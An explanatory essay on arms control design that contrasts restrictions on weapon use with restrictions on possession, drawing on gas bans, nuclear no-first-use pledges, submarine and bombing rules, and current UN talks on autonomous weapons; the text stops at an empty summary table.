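# Restricting the Use or the Possession of Weapons: Arms Control Design and Military AI

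## What a weapons rule can restrict

Arms control is the limitation of weapons by agreement between states. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) uses the term for any agreement to control the research, development, production, fielding or employment of a weapon, its features or its delivery system. The best-known agreements are treaties, but a custom, a political promise or an unspoken understanding can also limit weapons. In the First World War, Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet without a treaty, after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed German soldiers found with one. Restraint of any kind is rare, however. States need limits most during an arms race or a war, when they trust one another least.

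A rule can restrict a weapon itself or what soldiers do with it. A *capability restriction* bans developing, producing, holding or transferring a weapon, or caps its number or performance. A *use restriction* limits or bans the use of a weapon but leaves states free to hold it. A state under a capability restriction gives something up in peacetime and goes to war without it, while a state under a use restriction keeps the weapon and promises to hold back when it has the most reason to use it.

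### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Scharre and Lamberth arrange arms control measures by the stages of a weapon's life, from access to the underlying technology, through development, production and stockpiling, to use in war. The nuclear-armed missile is a good example because states have negotiated rules for almost every stage.

Arms control can start as early as research and the spread of know-how. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, every member except five recognised nuclear powers forgoes nuclear weapons and in exchange keeps access to civilian nuclear energy. Many people at the time expected 25 to 30 nuclear states within a few decades, and there are nine. Much of that success comes from the difficulty of building a bomb, and few other weapons are as hard to build. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that European powers signed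 agreements between 1868 and 1936 on bullets, gas, aircraft, submarines and warships, but none tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine.

Development follows research and turns known science into a weapon. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco bans the development, manufacture, possession and stationing of nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. A state that develops a warhead will want to test it. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but its members could still test underground and continue building weapons.

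A treaty can forbid states to keep missiles they have already built, or it can cap how many they keep. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up an entire class of missile in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Their agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s onwards instead capped the long-range arsenals that both sides kept.

*Testing or deployment limits* govern what forces do with a weapon short of using it in war, such as tests, exercises or stationing. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans stationing nuclear weapons in space, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans placing them on the ocean floor, but neither reduces any country's arsenal. The ban on atmospheric tests is also a limit of this kind.

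A rule can also restrict the sale of weapons. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement formed in 1987, agree to limit exports of missile technology that many of them possess. Scharre and Lamberth call such arrangements security cartels because the members keep an advantage by denying it to others. They add that the rapid spread of drones has strained the regime.

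The last stage is use. Few rules govern the use of nuclear missiles, but a government can offer a *no-first-use pledge*, a promise to use a weapon only after an opponent has used it. For other weapons, states have often restricted use first. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, for instance, banned the use of gas in war but left its members free to stockpile it.

The stage at which a rule applies also determines how long a violation takes. A state that has given up a class of missile must design, build and test one before it can fire it, and its rivals may notice. Arms control specialists use the term *breakout* for a quick move from compliance to a usable forbidden capability. A state can violate a use restriction immediately, because the weapon is ready and using it takes a single order.

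### Total bans and conditional rules

Rules also differ in whether they make exceptions for circumstance. A *total ban* makes none, and it may cover use, possession or both. A *conditional rule* is a use restriction that permits the weapon only against some targets or in some settings. Its nearest counterpart among capability restrictions is the cap, which lets a state own some of a weapon, up to a limit.

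| | Use restriction | Capability restriction |
|---|---|---|
| **Total ban** | Protocol I to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (1980): no use of weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987): no ground-launched intermediate-range missiles for either superpower |
| **Conditional rule or cap** | London Protocol (1936): submarines may sink merchant ships only after seeing to the safety of the crew | Washington Naval Treaty (1922): limits on the number and size of warships |

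The convention in the first cell, *CCW* for short, is a framework treaty whose protocols each restrict one kind of weapon. Some treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Mine Ban Treaty, belong in both columns of the upper row because they forbid members to use the weapon as well as to make or hold it.

Scharre and Lamberth find that total bans have generally survived war better than conditional rules. They argue that enemies who cannot negotiate during a war need a line that both can see. "No gas" is a much clearer line than "bomb only defended cities", and in the World Wars the belligerents gradually extended submarine attacks and bombing to targets that the rules had put off limits. Complicated rules have done better in peacetime. The American and Soviet missile treaties were full of technical detail, but they had only two parties and dealt with arsenals, so nobody had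 to apply them in combat.

This evidence does not isolate the effect of the rules, because the weapons differed too. Armies lost little by giving up expanding bullets, which the Hague conference of 1899 banned from war, whereas submarines and bombers were among the most valuable weapons of their day. Scharre and Lamberth rank military value as the most important influence on whether states want arms control. They suggest that a complete ban on submarines or military aircraft might have held where partial rules collapsed. Governments attempted a complete ban on submarines in 1899 and again at the Washington conference of 1921–1922, but it never entered into force, and a rule that would be easy to follow does not help if the naval powers will not sign it.

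Drafters sometimes write a ban's exceptions into the definition of the banned weapon. Members of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions promise never to use cluster munitions under any circumstances, but the treaty's definition excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, engages a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. This definition let Australia keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions, as it had insisted. The ban has the moral force of a total ban, although several armies kept weapons that a layman would call cluster munitions.

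### Rules on weapons and rules on attacks

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, already contains a division close to the one between capability and use. *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, distinguishes the basic rules on the conduct of hostilities from the prohibitions and limits on particular weapons. Weapons law concerns the weapon itself, so a weapon that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, or that cannot be directed at a military target, is unlawful whatever the target.

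Three main rules on attacks apply to every weapon, including the rifle. *Distinction* requires an attacker to direct each attack at a specific military objective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan 2026) cites an example from the literature in which a soldier fires blindly into a wood because she hears rustling. She probably violates this principle, but she probably does not if she is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence of an attack planned from that wood. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a military objective when the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rule on *precautions* requires a commander to do everything feasible to reduce civilian harm, even where the harm would not be excessive.

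All three principles depend on the situation, so they already place conditions on the use of every lawful weapon. A new use restriction therefore changes something only if it is narrower or more exact than these principles, for example by excluding a whole category of targets that a commander could otherwise weigh case by case.

States connect the two bodies of law when they review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers first establish whether the item is a new weapon, means or method of warfare. They then look for a specific treaty that prohibits or restricts it. If none does, they look for a general rule that does. They assess the item's normal or expected use,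 not its possible misuse.

If a weapon would be unlawful in all circumstances, it must stay out of service. If it would be unlawful only in some, the reviewers attach conditions, which the armed forces write into their operating procedures or rules of engagement. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers can approve it and give commanders a checklist for its use. For AI systems whose behavior their developers cannot explain, Buchan expects stricter conditions, such as defensive use only or direct human control throughout deployment.

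A review can thus produce a total ban or a conditional rule within a single defence ministry, but it gives other governments little assurance. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, yet Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out reviews. Those that do tend to work in secret. The United States, which has not joined, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it to. Views also differ on when a modified weapon counts as new. Buchan would ask for another review only after a material change, such as converting software that guards a state's own networks into software that pursues attackers into their networks. Australia's guidance extends the review of autonomous weapons throughout their service life.

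### Autonomous weapons

An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Navies have had such weapons for decades. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy and others mount on ships as a last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it searches for them, tracks them and fires on its own. The crew can also switch it to a mode in which a person decides when to fire. The gun, mount and radar are the same in both modes, and an observer on another ship could not tell which one the crew had chosen.

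A use restriction could regulate when a crew may switch a ship's defenses to automatic mode. A capability restriction on autonomy would have to remove that mode, and the ship would lose its protection against missiles that arrive faster than a sailor can react.

The United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed in its *Rolling text* (2025) that a weapon still counts as autonomous when an operator has set the parameters of its targets in advance. The group's final wording, from September 2026, covers a system that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention. Taken literally, this would include a weapon with an automatic mode that its crew never turns on. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis of the wording published by EJIL: Talk!, warns that the definition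 might also cover sensors and software in a military network merely because they could feed into an autonomous attack.

The group works under the CCW, where states decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block an agreement. In November 2026, the parties extended the discussions for two years without committing themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In these talks, *human judgement and control* refers to the role humans must keep in the use of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists this requirement among the elements that any future treaty must retain.

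### Acceptance and verification

A weapons rule is unlikely to restrain anyone for long if armed forces will not accept its design or others cannot check compliance.

Whether states accept a restriction on a weapon depends largely on what their forces would lose. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical weapons, but governments have outlawed chemical weapons almost everywhere and have not come close to abolishing nuclear ones, because a nuclear arsenal is worth much more to its owner. Military value is not the whole explanation, since most states have renounced gas even though it is useful in battle, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks.

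*Verification* is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping a rule. It matters because restraint in war is rarely one-sided. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Verification can be elaborate, like the inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, or very simple. The Washington Naval Treaty had no verification provision, perhaps because its drafters assumed that nobody could build a battleship in secret. Inspection also carries a risk, because an inspector who can confirm that a weapon complies may learn how to defeat it.

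For much of the twentieth century, a state gave up less by promising not to use a weapon than by scrapping it, but a ban on possession was easier to verify. Outsiders could count missiles and dismantled launchers in peacetime, whereas they could test a promise about use only in war. AI makes bans on possession harder to verify. A bomb with a target-recognition algorithm can look exactly like one without, and, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, a state could change the software after inspectors left, far faster than it could build more missiles.

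## Bans on use and no-first-use pledges

A ban on use lets each side keep the forbidden weapon, so either can retaliate in kind if the other breaks the ban. A government that would rather fight a war without gas than one in which both sides use it, for example, has a reason to comply even if no court will ever try it for a violation. Scharre and Lamberth conclude from their survey of past agreements that fear of reprisal restrains armies in wartime far more than fear of legal consequences.

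Gas is the best test of this idea because states banned its use in 1899 and again in 1925, and a world war followed each ban.

### The 1899 declaration and its failure

Delegates at the Hague conference of 1899 adopted the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* before poison gas was a practical weapon. Its parties agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The promise applied only in a war between parties, and it lapsed as soon as a non-party joined either side. Britain did not join the declaration until August 1907, according to correspondence published by the UK Foreign Office (1907).

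The declaration covered only projectiles whose sole object was to spread gas, which left out shells that also scattered shrapnel and gas released from cylinders. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, to little effect. Germany fired 3,000 shells of chemical irritant at British troops in October and 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions in January 1915, but these attacks also failed. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the Allied lines, killing or injuring 6,000 French troops. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth call this technically correct, but note that Germany had already fired gas shells twice.

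Better drafting would probably not have saved the ban, because no country had a stock of gas ready to retaliate against a violation. The British needed five months to prepare their own chlorine attack at Loos, where the wind blew some of the gas back into their trenches. Commanders on all sides were desperate to break the stalemate and did not know how little gas would achieve. Germany also feared that France would use gas first, and a government has little reason to keep a rule that it expects its opponent to break soon.

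By the end of World War I, the warring countries had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead, and it killed few soldiers who had protective equipment. Armies therefore entered World War II with a much lower opinion of the military value of gas.

### The Geneva Protocol

*The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders 2026) traces the 1925 ban to a League of Nations conference on the arms trade, where the American delegation proposed to prohibit the export of poison gas. Other delegates objected that this would favour countries with a large chemical industry, which could go on making gas while everyone else lost the chance to buy it. The Italian general Alberto de Marinis argued that a trade ban mattered far less than a promise by all states not to wage chemical war.

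A ban on production also looked impractical. Many war gases were ordinary industrial chemicals, and a committee at the Washington conference of 1921–1922 had concluded that governments could neither supervise research nor restrict the manufacture of a particular gas. The delegates in Geneva therefore chose to ban use, which required no factory inspections. They took the ban from a 1922 treaty that had never entered into force and, at Poland's insistence, extended it to bacteriological warfare.

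The resulting Protocol is barely a page long, and 146 states had joined it by April 2025. It binds the parties only "as between themselves", according to the text published by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security. Zanders explains that this wording makes the Protocol a contract, so if one belligerent uses gas, its victim may reply with gas. A party also has no obligation to an enemy that has not joined or is not a recognised state, such as a colony or an insurgent group.

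Many governments attached reservations when they joined the Geneva Protocol. France declared in 1926 that the Protocol bound it only towards other parties, and would no longer bind it towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules. The Soviet Union made the same two reservations in 1928 and Britain in 1930, according to ProCon's list of members. The United States did not join until 1975, and also reserved the right to answer a chemical attack with chemical weapons. NTI concludes that the reservations and the contractual form turned the Protocol into a no-first-use agreement. The Protocol has no verification mechanism.

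The reservations, which can look like loopholes, also served to warn potential violators of retaliation in kind. A state that kept gas but pledged never to use it, even in response to a gas attack, would have given up the deterrent effect of its stock. Most parties have since withdrawn their reservations to avoid contradicting later conventions that ban possession of biological and chemical weapons.

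### Restraint between equals and attacks on the weak

All the major powers had chemical weapons when the Second World War broke out. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each stockpiled tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. They bombed one another's cities, yet none used gas against the others in battle to any meaningful extent. A few known incidents involving German and Polish troops in Poland may have been accidental or unauthorised.

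Scharre and Lamberth argue that both sides showed this restraint because they had learned from the previous war that gas would not decide the outcome, and knew that the enemy would answer in kind. Law alone cannot explain it, since the United States had not yet joined the Protocol, and moral scruple cannot explain Germany's restraint, since its government was murdering people in gas chambers. The rule was also easy to follow. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied tacit bargaining between enemies, pointed out that "no gas" avoids the questions of how much, where and against whom that "some gas" raises. Governments could also keep their gas in central stores, so a local commander had little opportunity to break the rule on his own.

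Restraint had limits even between equals. Britain planned to use gas against occupied ports if Germany invaded, and the United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan.

States that expected no reply in kind did use gas. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–1936, although both countries had joined the Protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used small amounts of gas against China, which had no chemical weapons. Iraq used gas extensively against Iran in the war of 1980–1988. Scharre and Lamberth report that both sides used it, so Iran could reply in kind for at least part of the war, but the evidence against Iraq is much stronger. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's forces used gas on their own population before and after the country joined the treaty banning chemical weapons.

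These cases fit the theory that fear of reprisal sustains a ban on use, but they do not prove it. Victims who could not retaliate with chemical weapons usually lacked gas masks as well, so gas was more effective against them, which gave attackers another reason to use it.

### When restraint is stable

Game theory can separate these influences. Suppose a war lasts many months, and each month a government can either hold back or secretly break the rule. Let G be its one-time gain from cheating, and p the chance that the opponent detects it. If the opponent detects it, restraint ends for good, and from the next month on the cheater is worse off by L each month than under mutual restraint. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the government gives to next month compared with this one. The value of d is low if the government is impatient or doubts that it will still be fighting next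 month.

Next month's loss is worth d × L today, the loss in the month after that d² × L, and so on. The series d + d² + d³ + … adds up to d/(1−d), so the whole stream of losses is worth d/(1−d) × L. The cheater suffers it only with probability p. Cheating therefore does not pay as long as

G ≤ p × d/(1−d) × L

With a gain of 2 and a loss of 2, if d = 0.9, the fraction d/(1−d) equals 9, so the expected penalty is 18p and a detection chance of about 0.11 is enough to deter cheating. At d = 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and detection must be certain. At any lower d, even certain detection is not enough to deter cheating. The same condition applies to a government that plans to cheat every month until someone notices, because it faces the same choice again after each undetected violation.

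In 1915, the expected gain from using gas was large because it might have broken the stalemate, and the penalty appeared small because no opponent had gas ready for a reply. By 1940, armies expected little gain and a heavy penalty. Detection was also nearly certain, since soldiers notice when they have been gassed. With autonomous weapons, they might never be able to prove which side first let a weapon choose its own targets. Britain's plan to use gas against a German invasion is consistent with this reasoning. A government that may not exist next month gives the future little weight, so the threat of a long gas war no longer restrains it.

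If the victim cannot retaliate and no one else will punish the attacker, L is zero and the attacker is not deterred at any value of p. In 1987, the United Nations empowered its Secretary-General to investigate alleged chemical attacks, and Zanders notes that the Protocol provided the legal basis. Investigators can establish that an attack took place, but this deters a government only if someone then punishes it. Outside powers can do so through sanctions or military action, although Assad evidently did not fear them enough to be deterred.

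The formula assumes that a single detected violation ends restraint permanently. If the victim retaliates for a month or two and then returns to the rule, the penalty is smaller, so deterring violations requires a higher chance of detection. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which could end a rule that both sides were keeping. The incidents in Poland did not start a gas war, so governments can evidently overlook a small violation when they value the rule.

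### No-first-use of nuclear weapons

Since acquiring nuclear weapons in 1964, China has promised not to use them first. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) repeats that the promise holds at any time and under any circumstances, and notes that none of the other four recognised nuclear powers has made the same promise. The disarmament ambassador Li Chijiang told a UN committee in October 2026 that the policy had not changed and would not change, according to *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

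In February 2026, the Government of India reaffirmed a no-first-use posture in its *Statement by India* to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. India's pledge is weaker than China's because its 2003 doctrine allows a nuclear response to a major chemical or biological attack. For this reason, Zhao (2021), in *China and the International Debate on No First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, counts only China's pledge as unconditional. Indian politicians have also hinted that India's pledge may not last. Dalton (2019), in *Much Ado About India's No-first-use Nuke Policy*, quotes Defence Minister Rajnath Singh as saying that what happens in future "depends on the circumstances". Alam, in *Deciphering India's No-First Use Policy in its Nuclear Doctrine* (June 2026), describes a robust public debate over whether to revisit the policy.

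The United States has never made a no-first-use pledge. It keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances that threaten its vital interests or those of its allies (Zhao 2026, *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*).

American supporters of a pledge argue that the United States would lose little by giving up first use. Its conventional forces are strong, and a nuclear strike on Russia or China would invite one on American cities, so a threat to strike first is hard to believe. They also expect a pledge to make crises safer. A government that fears a surprise attack on its arsenal may feel it has to fire its missiles before it loses them, and a credible American promise would relieve some of that pressure. *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks* (Mount 2024) makes the case with regard to China.

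Opponents of an American no-first-use pledge worry mainly about its effect on allies. Japan, South Korea and the European members of NATO rely on American protection against conventional, chemical and biological attacks as well as nuclear ones. If the United States ruled out a nuclear response to an overwhelming conventional invasion, an aggressor might take more risks, and an ally might decide to build its own bomb. The Biden administration considered a no-first-use policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review but rejected it as too risky, given the strategic damage that competitors could do with non-nuclear weapons.

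Opponents add that rivals would not believe an American pledge. This is hard to reconcile with the fear that a pledge would embolden them, since a rival that disbelieves a promise has no reason to act on it. The argument about allies still holds, because Japan could take the pledge seriously even if China dismissed it. Much therefore depends on whether the threat of first use deters any attack that American conventional forces alone would not.

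### Can anyone check a no-first-use pledge?

Critics call nuclear no-first-use pledges unverifiable because a missile that can retaliate can also strike first. Other governments want confidence before any attack, but the pledge concerns a future order, which they cannot verify in advance. A violation would be obvious, but by then it would be too late. An army can survive a first gas attack and respond, whereas a successful nuclear first strike might destroy much of the force meant to retaliate.

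Zhao reports that American strategists expect China to threaten nuclear escalation if it faces defeat in a conventional war, despite its no-first-use pledge. The EU told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that China's rapid build-up and lack of transparency raised serious doubts about the pledge. Chinese analysts, in turn, see the American aim of limiting damage from a retaliatory strike as a sign that Washington is preparing to fight a nuclear war, Zhao notes.

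Defenders of no-first-use pledges reply that outsiders can observe a country's nuclear posture even if they cannot read its intentions. A state that plans only to retaliate can store its warheads away from its missiles and keep few forces on alert. Before a surprise attack, it would have to bring the warheads out and fit them to the missiles, which takes time and which foreign intelligence services may notice.

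China's nuclear posture has long been consistent with its no-first-use pledge. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026 and stored the vast majority of them separately from their launchers. Perhaps 34 at most were with operational forces. The world's nuclear powers together kept between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

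But the evidence is becoming less reassuring. The US Department of Defense believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and may fit warheads to some mobile missiles during peacetime exercises. American officials have also told Kristensen and Korda privately that Chinese submarines may carry nuclear warheads on patrol. India also seems to be moving toward deploying warheads in peacetime. Outlook Business (2026) reports that SIPRI classed 12 Indian warheads as deployed for the first time, which suggests India may be departing from its practice of storing warheads and delivery systems separately.

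None of this proves that either government has abandoned its pledge. A country with few warheads may worry that an enemy could destroy them in storage, and Kristensen and Korda think China's deployments are probably meant to strengthen its ability to retaliate. Steps that make retaliation more certain strengthen the penalty for attacking China, but they also remove the visible delay that made its pledge easier to believe. The clearest example is a missile submarine, which suits a second strike because it is hard to find, but has to carry its warheads to sea.

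Posture is also hard to observe precisely. Kristensen and Korda base their figures on the forces they can see and on estimates of how much plutonium and enriched uranium each country has produced. Official data on American and Russian deployments ended when the New START treaty expired in February 2026. China releases little, saying only that its forces are on a "moderate" level of alert in normal times. It argues that openness about policy is more useful than openness about numbers. It calls its no-first-use pledge its most practical transparency measure, but the pledge will not persuade anyone who already doubts that it is sincere.

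China sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft no-first-use treaty in 1994 and proposed a mutual pledge again in 2024. In *Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian*, Shen offers to negotiate a binding agreement if the United States doubts China's word. A treaty would make a violation more politically damaging, but it would not make intentions easier to see. Limits on how many warheads a country may keep with its missiles would do more, but they would need the kind of inspections that nuclear powers have found hardest to accept.

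### Blinding lasers

In 1995, the parties to the CCW adopted Protocol IV, which bans the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but not their development, production or possession. The ban applies whether blinding is a weapon's only combat function or one of several. The drafters thus avoided the weakness of the 1899 gas declaration, which covered only projectiles with the "sole object" of spreading gas.

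The ban on blinding lasers is narrow in other respects. Soldiers may still use lasers to find ranges, guide bombs or disable optical equipment, even if this accidentally blinds someone. They may also use "dazzlers", which blind a person temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth consider the ban a remarkable success so far and credit the dazzler for much of it, because it gives armies a similar battlefield effect without the lasting injury. They also think that banning weapons by their intended effect suits a new technology better than setting technical limits, which may soon be outdated.

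The gain from cheating is therefore small, so even a weak penalty may deter it. For the same reason, the protocol is little evidence that a ban on use would hold for a weapon that armies badly wanted.

Protocol IV's transfer ban resembles the American proposal that failed in 1925. Delegates objected that the countries producing gas would keep both the weapon and the freedom to use it. Protocol IV avoids this objection by also banning use, so countries that have blinding lasers may not lawfully fire them at countries that cannot buy them.

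## Limits on targets, places and circumstances

Under a conditional rule, whoever fires the weapon must judge during a fight whether the target, place or moment is permitted. States tried such rules for submarines and bombers before the Second World War, and later for incendiary weapons, mines and cyberattacks.

### Submarines and merchant ships

Naval custom allowed a warship to attack enemy warships without warning, but not merchant ships. A captain who met a merchant ship had to stop and search it for contraband. He could seize the cargo or the whole ship, and in some circumstances sink it, but only after providing for the safety of the crew. These rules, known as prize law, had developed for surface warships.

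The London Naval Treaty of 1930 applied them to submarines. A submarine may not sink a merchant ship until it has put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or resists a search. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if land or another vessel is close enough to make them safe in the current sea and weather. Most of the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1936, so governments restated these rules in the London Protocol. The protocol took effect on 6 November 1936, according to the UK Government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*, and all the great powers soon accepted it.

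A submarine survived by hiding, and each step of the procedure made that harder. It had to surface to give a warning, which gave the merchant captain time to ram it, fire on it or radio its position to the nearest warship. If the search turned up contraband, the submarine had few sailors to spare to take the ship to port and no room for the people on board. Lifeboats did not count as a place of safety far from land, so a commander who followed the rule exactly often had to let the ship go.

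Early in the First World War, German submarines fired warning shots, searched merchant ships and saw to the safety of their crews. Britain, which had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913, assured the United States that they would never fire first, but told their captains that they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915, Germany answered the British blockade by declaring a war zone around the British Isles, where it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused, partly because it thought submarines could not follow the old law effectively.

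In May 1915, a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. American protests led Germany to partly limit its submarine attacks for a time, but in January 1917 it abandoned all limits in the hope of breaking the stalemate. The United States declared war in April.

The rules of 1930 and 1936 did not solve these problems. On the day Britain entered the Second World War, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow prize law. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and even unarmed ships could now report a submarine by radio. Within weeks, Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that were clearly hostile, sailed without lights near Britain, or used their radios when stopped. Scharre and Lamberth think it would be unfair to call this permission to attack civilian ships, because a merchant ship that did these things had in effect joined the fighting. Almost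 everything that protected a merchant ship from submarines also weakened its claim to protection under the rule. By December 1941, nobody was trying to save the rule, and the United States Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Fear of reprisal did little to protect merchant ships from submarines. Morrow's draft book on wartime compliance, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), gives submarine warfare in the World Wars as an example of a violation that helps one side far more than the other. The United States depended on merchant ships to supply its forces in the Pacific, but Japan did not retaliate by sending its submarines against them.

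### The bombing of cities

The Hague conference of 1907 prohibited attacks "by whatever means" on undefended towns and buildings. Its delegates had aircraft in mind, but did not foresee how little any defence could do against them. By the late 1930s, even London was practically defenceless against bombers. Yet the rule, read literally, made a city a lawful target if it had a few anti-aircraft guns.

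Negotiators drafted fuller rules in 1923, but states never adopted them. The rules would have required aircrews not to attack a military target if they could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front line, aircrews could have bombed a town if the concentration of troops there was important enough to justify the danger to civilians. In 1938, the League of Nations unanimously condemned the intentional bombing of civilians, but factories, ports and railway stations were still legitimate targets, and most of them stood in or near cities.

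When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the belligerents not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Poland heavily, and argued that Warsaw was a lawful target because it had defences. Poland managed only one air raid on Germany in reply.

Germany was much more careful with Britain, which could retaliate. Hitler forbade air attacks on the British navy unless Britain attacked first. Britain bombed German ships but not targets on land, where civilians were at greater risk. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam, but Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain then began to bomb oil, rail and industrial targets in German cities such as Hamburg and Cologne. Its crews officially aimed at military targets but missed so often that the bombing was indiscriminate in practice. Germany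 responded with small raids on British industry and airfields, and only Hitler could order attacks on civilians in reprisal. On the night of 24 August, several German crews lost their way and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin, and Germany launched the Blitz.

Scharre and Lamberth blame accident, miscalculation and emotion for the collapse, since neither government had concluded that bombing cities would benefit it. But the limits had been loosening for months before the bombers went astray. Britain had gone from bombing ships to bombing targets inside cities. It could defend each step as consistent with the rule, but the Germans being bombed saw an attack on a city.

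The crews could hardly have done better with the equipment they had. Wrage recalls in *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms* that American bomber crews joked early in the war that they could hit any city as long as it was big enough. Crews could not keep a promise to bomb only the railway yards of Cologne.

### Incendiary weapons, mines and power grids

Two of the original 1980 CCW protocols set conditional rules. Protocol III regulates incendiary weapons, which set fire to their targets. It bans all incendiary attacks on civilians, and it bans air-delivered incendiaries against military targets within a concentration of civilians, which would rule out firebombing like that of the Second World War. An army may still use ground-launched incendiaries against such a target if the target is clearly separate from the civilians and the army takes all feasible precautions.

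The limit on aircraft is fairly easy to apply, since a pilot usually knows whether there is a town below, but artillery officers have to decide what counts as clear separation. The definition of an incendiary weapon has caused more trouble than either limit. The definition leaves out white phosphorus because armies use it mainly to make smoke, although it also burns people. Israel used white phosphorus in populated areas of Gaza in 2008 and 2009. Syrian and Russian forces have used incendiary weapons against civilians in Syria.

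Protocol II restricts where armies may lay mines, to protect civilians. An army may not lay them in or near a town unless an enemy military objective is nearby or fences or signs warn civilians of the minefield. Troops cannot fence off mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery, so they may scatter mines this way only if they can record the location accurately or if a mechanism disables each mine after a time.

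Many armies ignored these rules, and some laid mines deliberately to harm civilians. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. Even a conscientious army would have had trouble complying, because its duties continued after it laid the mines. Fences fall down, maps get lost and retreating units leave their minefields behind. Injuries may also come years after the war, when there is no enemy left to retaliate. The self-disabling mechanism avoids much of this by replacing a rule about conduct with one about design. An army can satisfy a design rule before the war, and compliance does not depend on soldiers remembering to mark or clear anything.

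States have also tried to limit what software may be used to attack. In 2015, a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace. Under one of them, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or disrupts its services to the public. The norm does not restrict developing or holding software for such an attack, or breaking into a power company's network and waiting there without damaging anything.

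In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors did not charge Russian military intelligence officers over the attack until 2020, and Russia denies responsibility. The word "intentionally" also creates a difficulty. In 2017, the NotPetya malware, which Western governments also attributed to Russian military intelligence, entered computers through Ukrainian accounting software and spread to companies around the world. Outsiders could not tell how much of the visible damage the attackers had intended.

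### Do total bans hold better?

The appendix to Scharre and Lamberth's survey can be used to quantify their finding that total bans outlast conditional rules. It lists 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 cluster munitions treaty. Nobody knows how well three of the ancient laws worked, and the proposed bans on submarines never took effect. The table below sorts the other 40 cases by whether the rule restricted use or capability and whether it was total or partial. The outcomes follow Scharre and Lamberth's ratings. "Held" includes successes with some violations, and the capability rows include rules that banned both use and possession.

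| Type of rule | Cases | Held | Held partly or for a time | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
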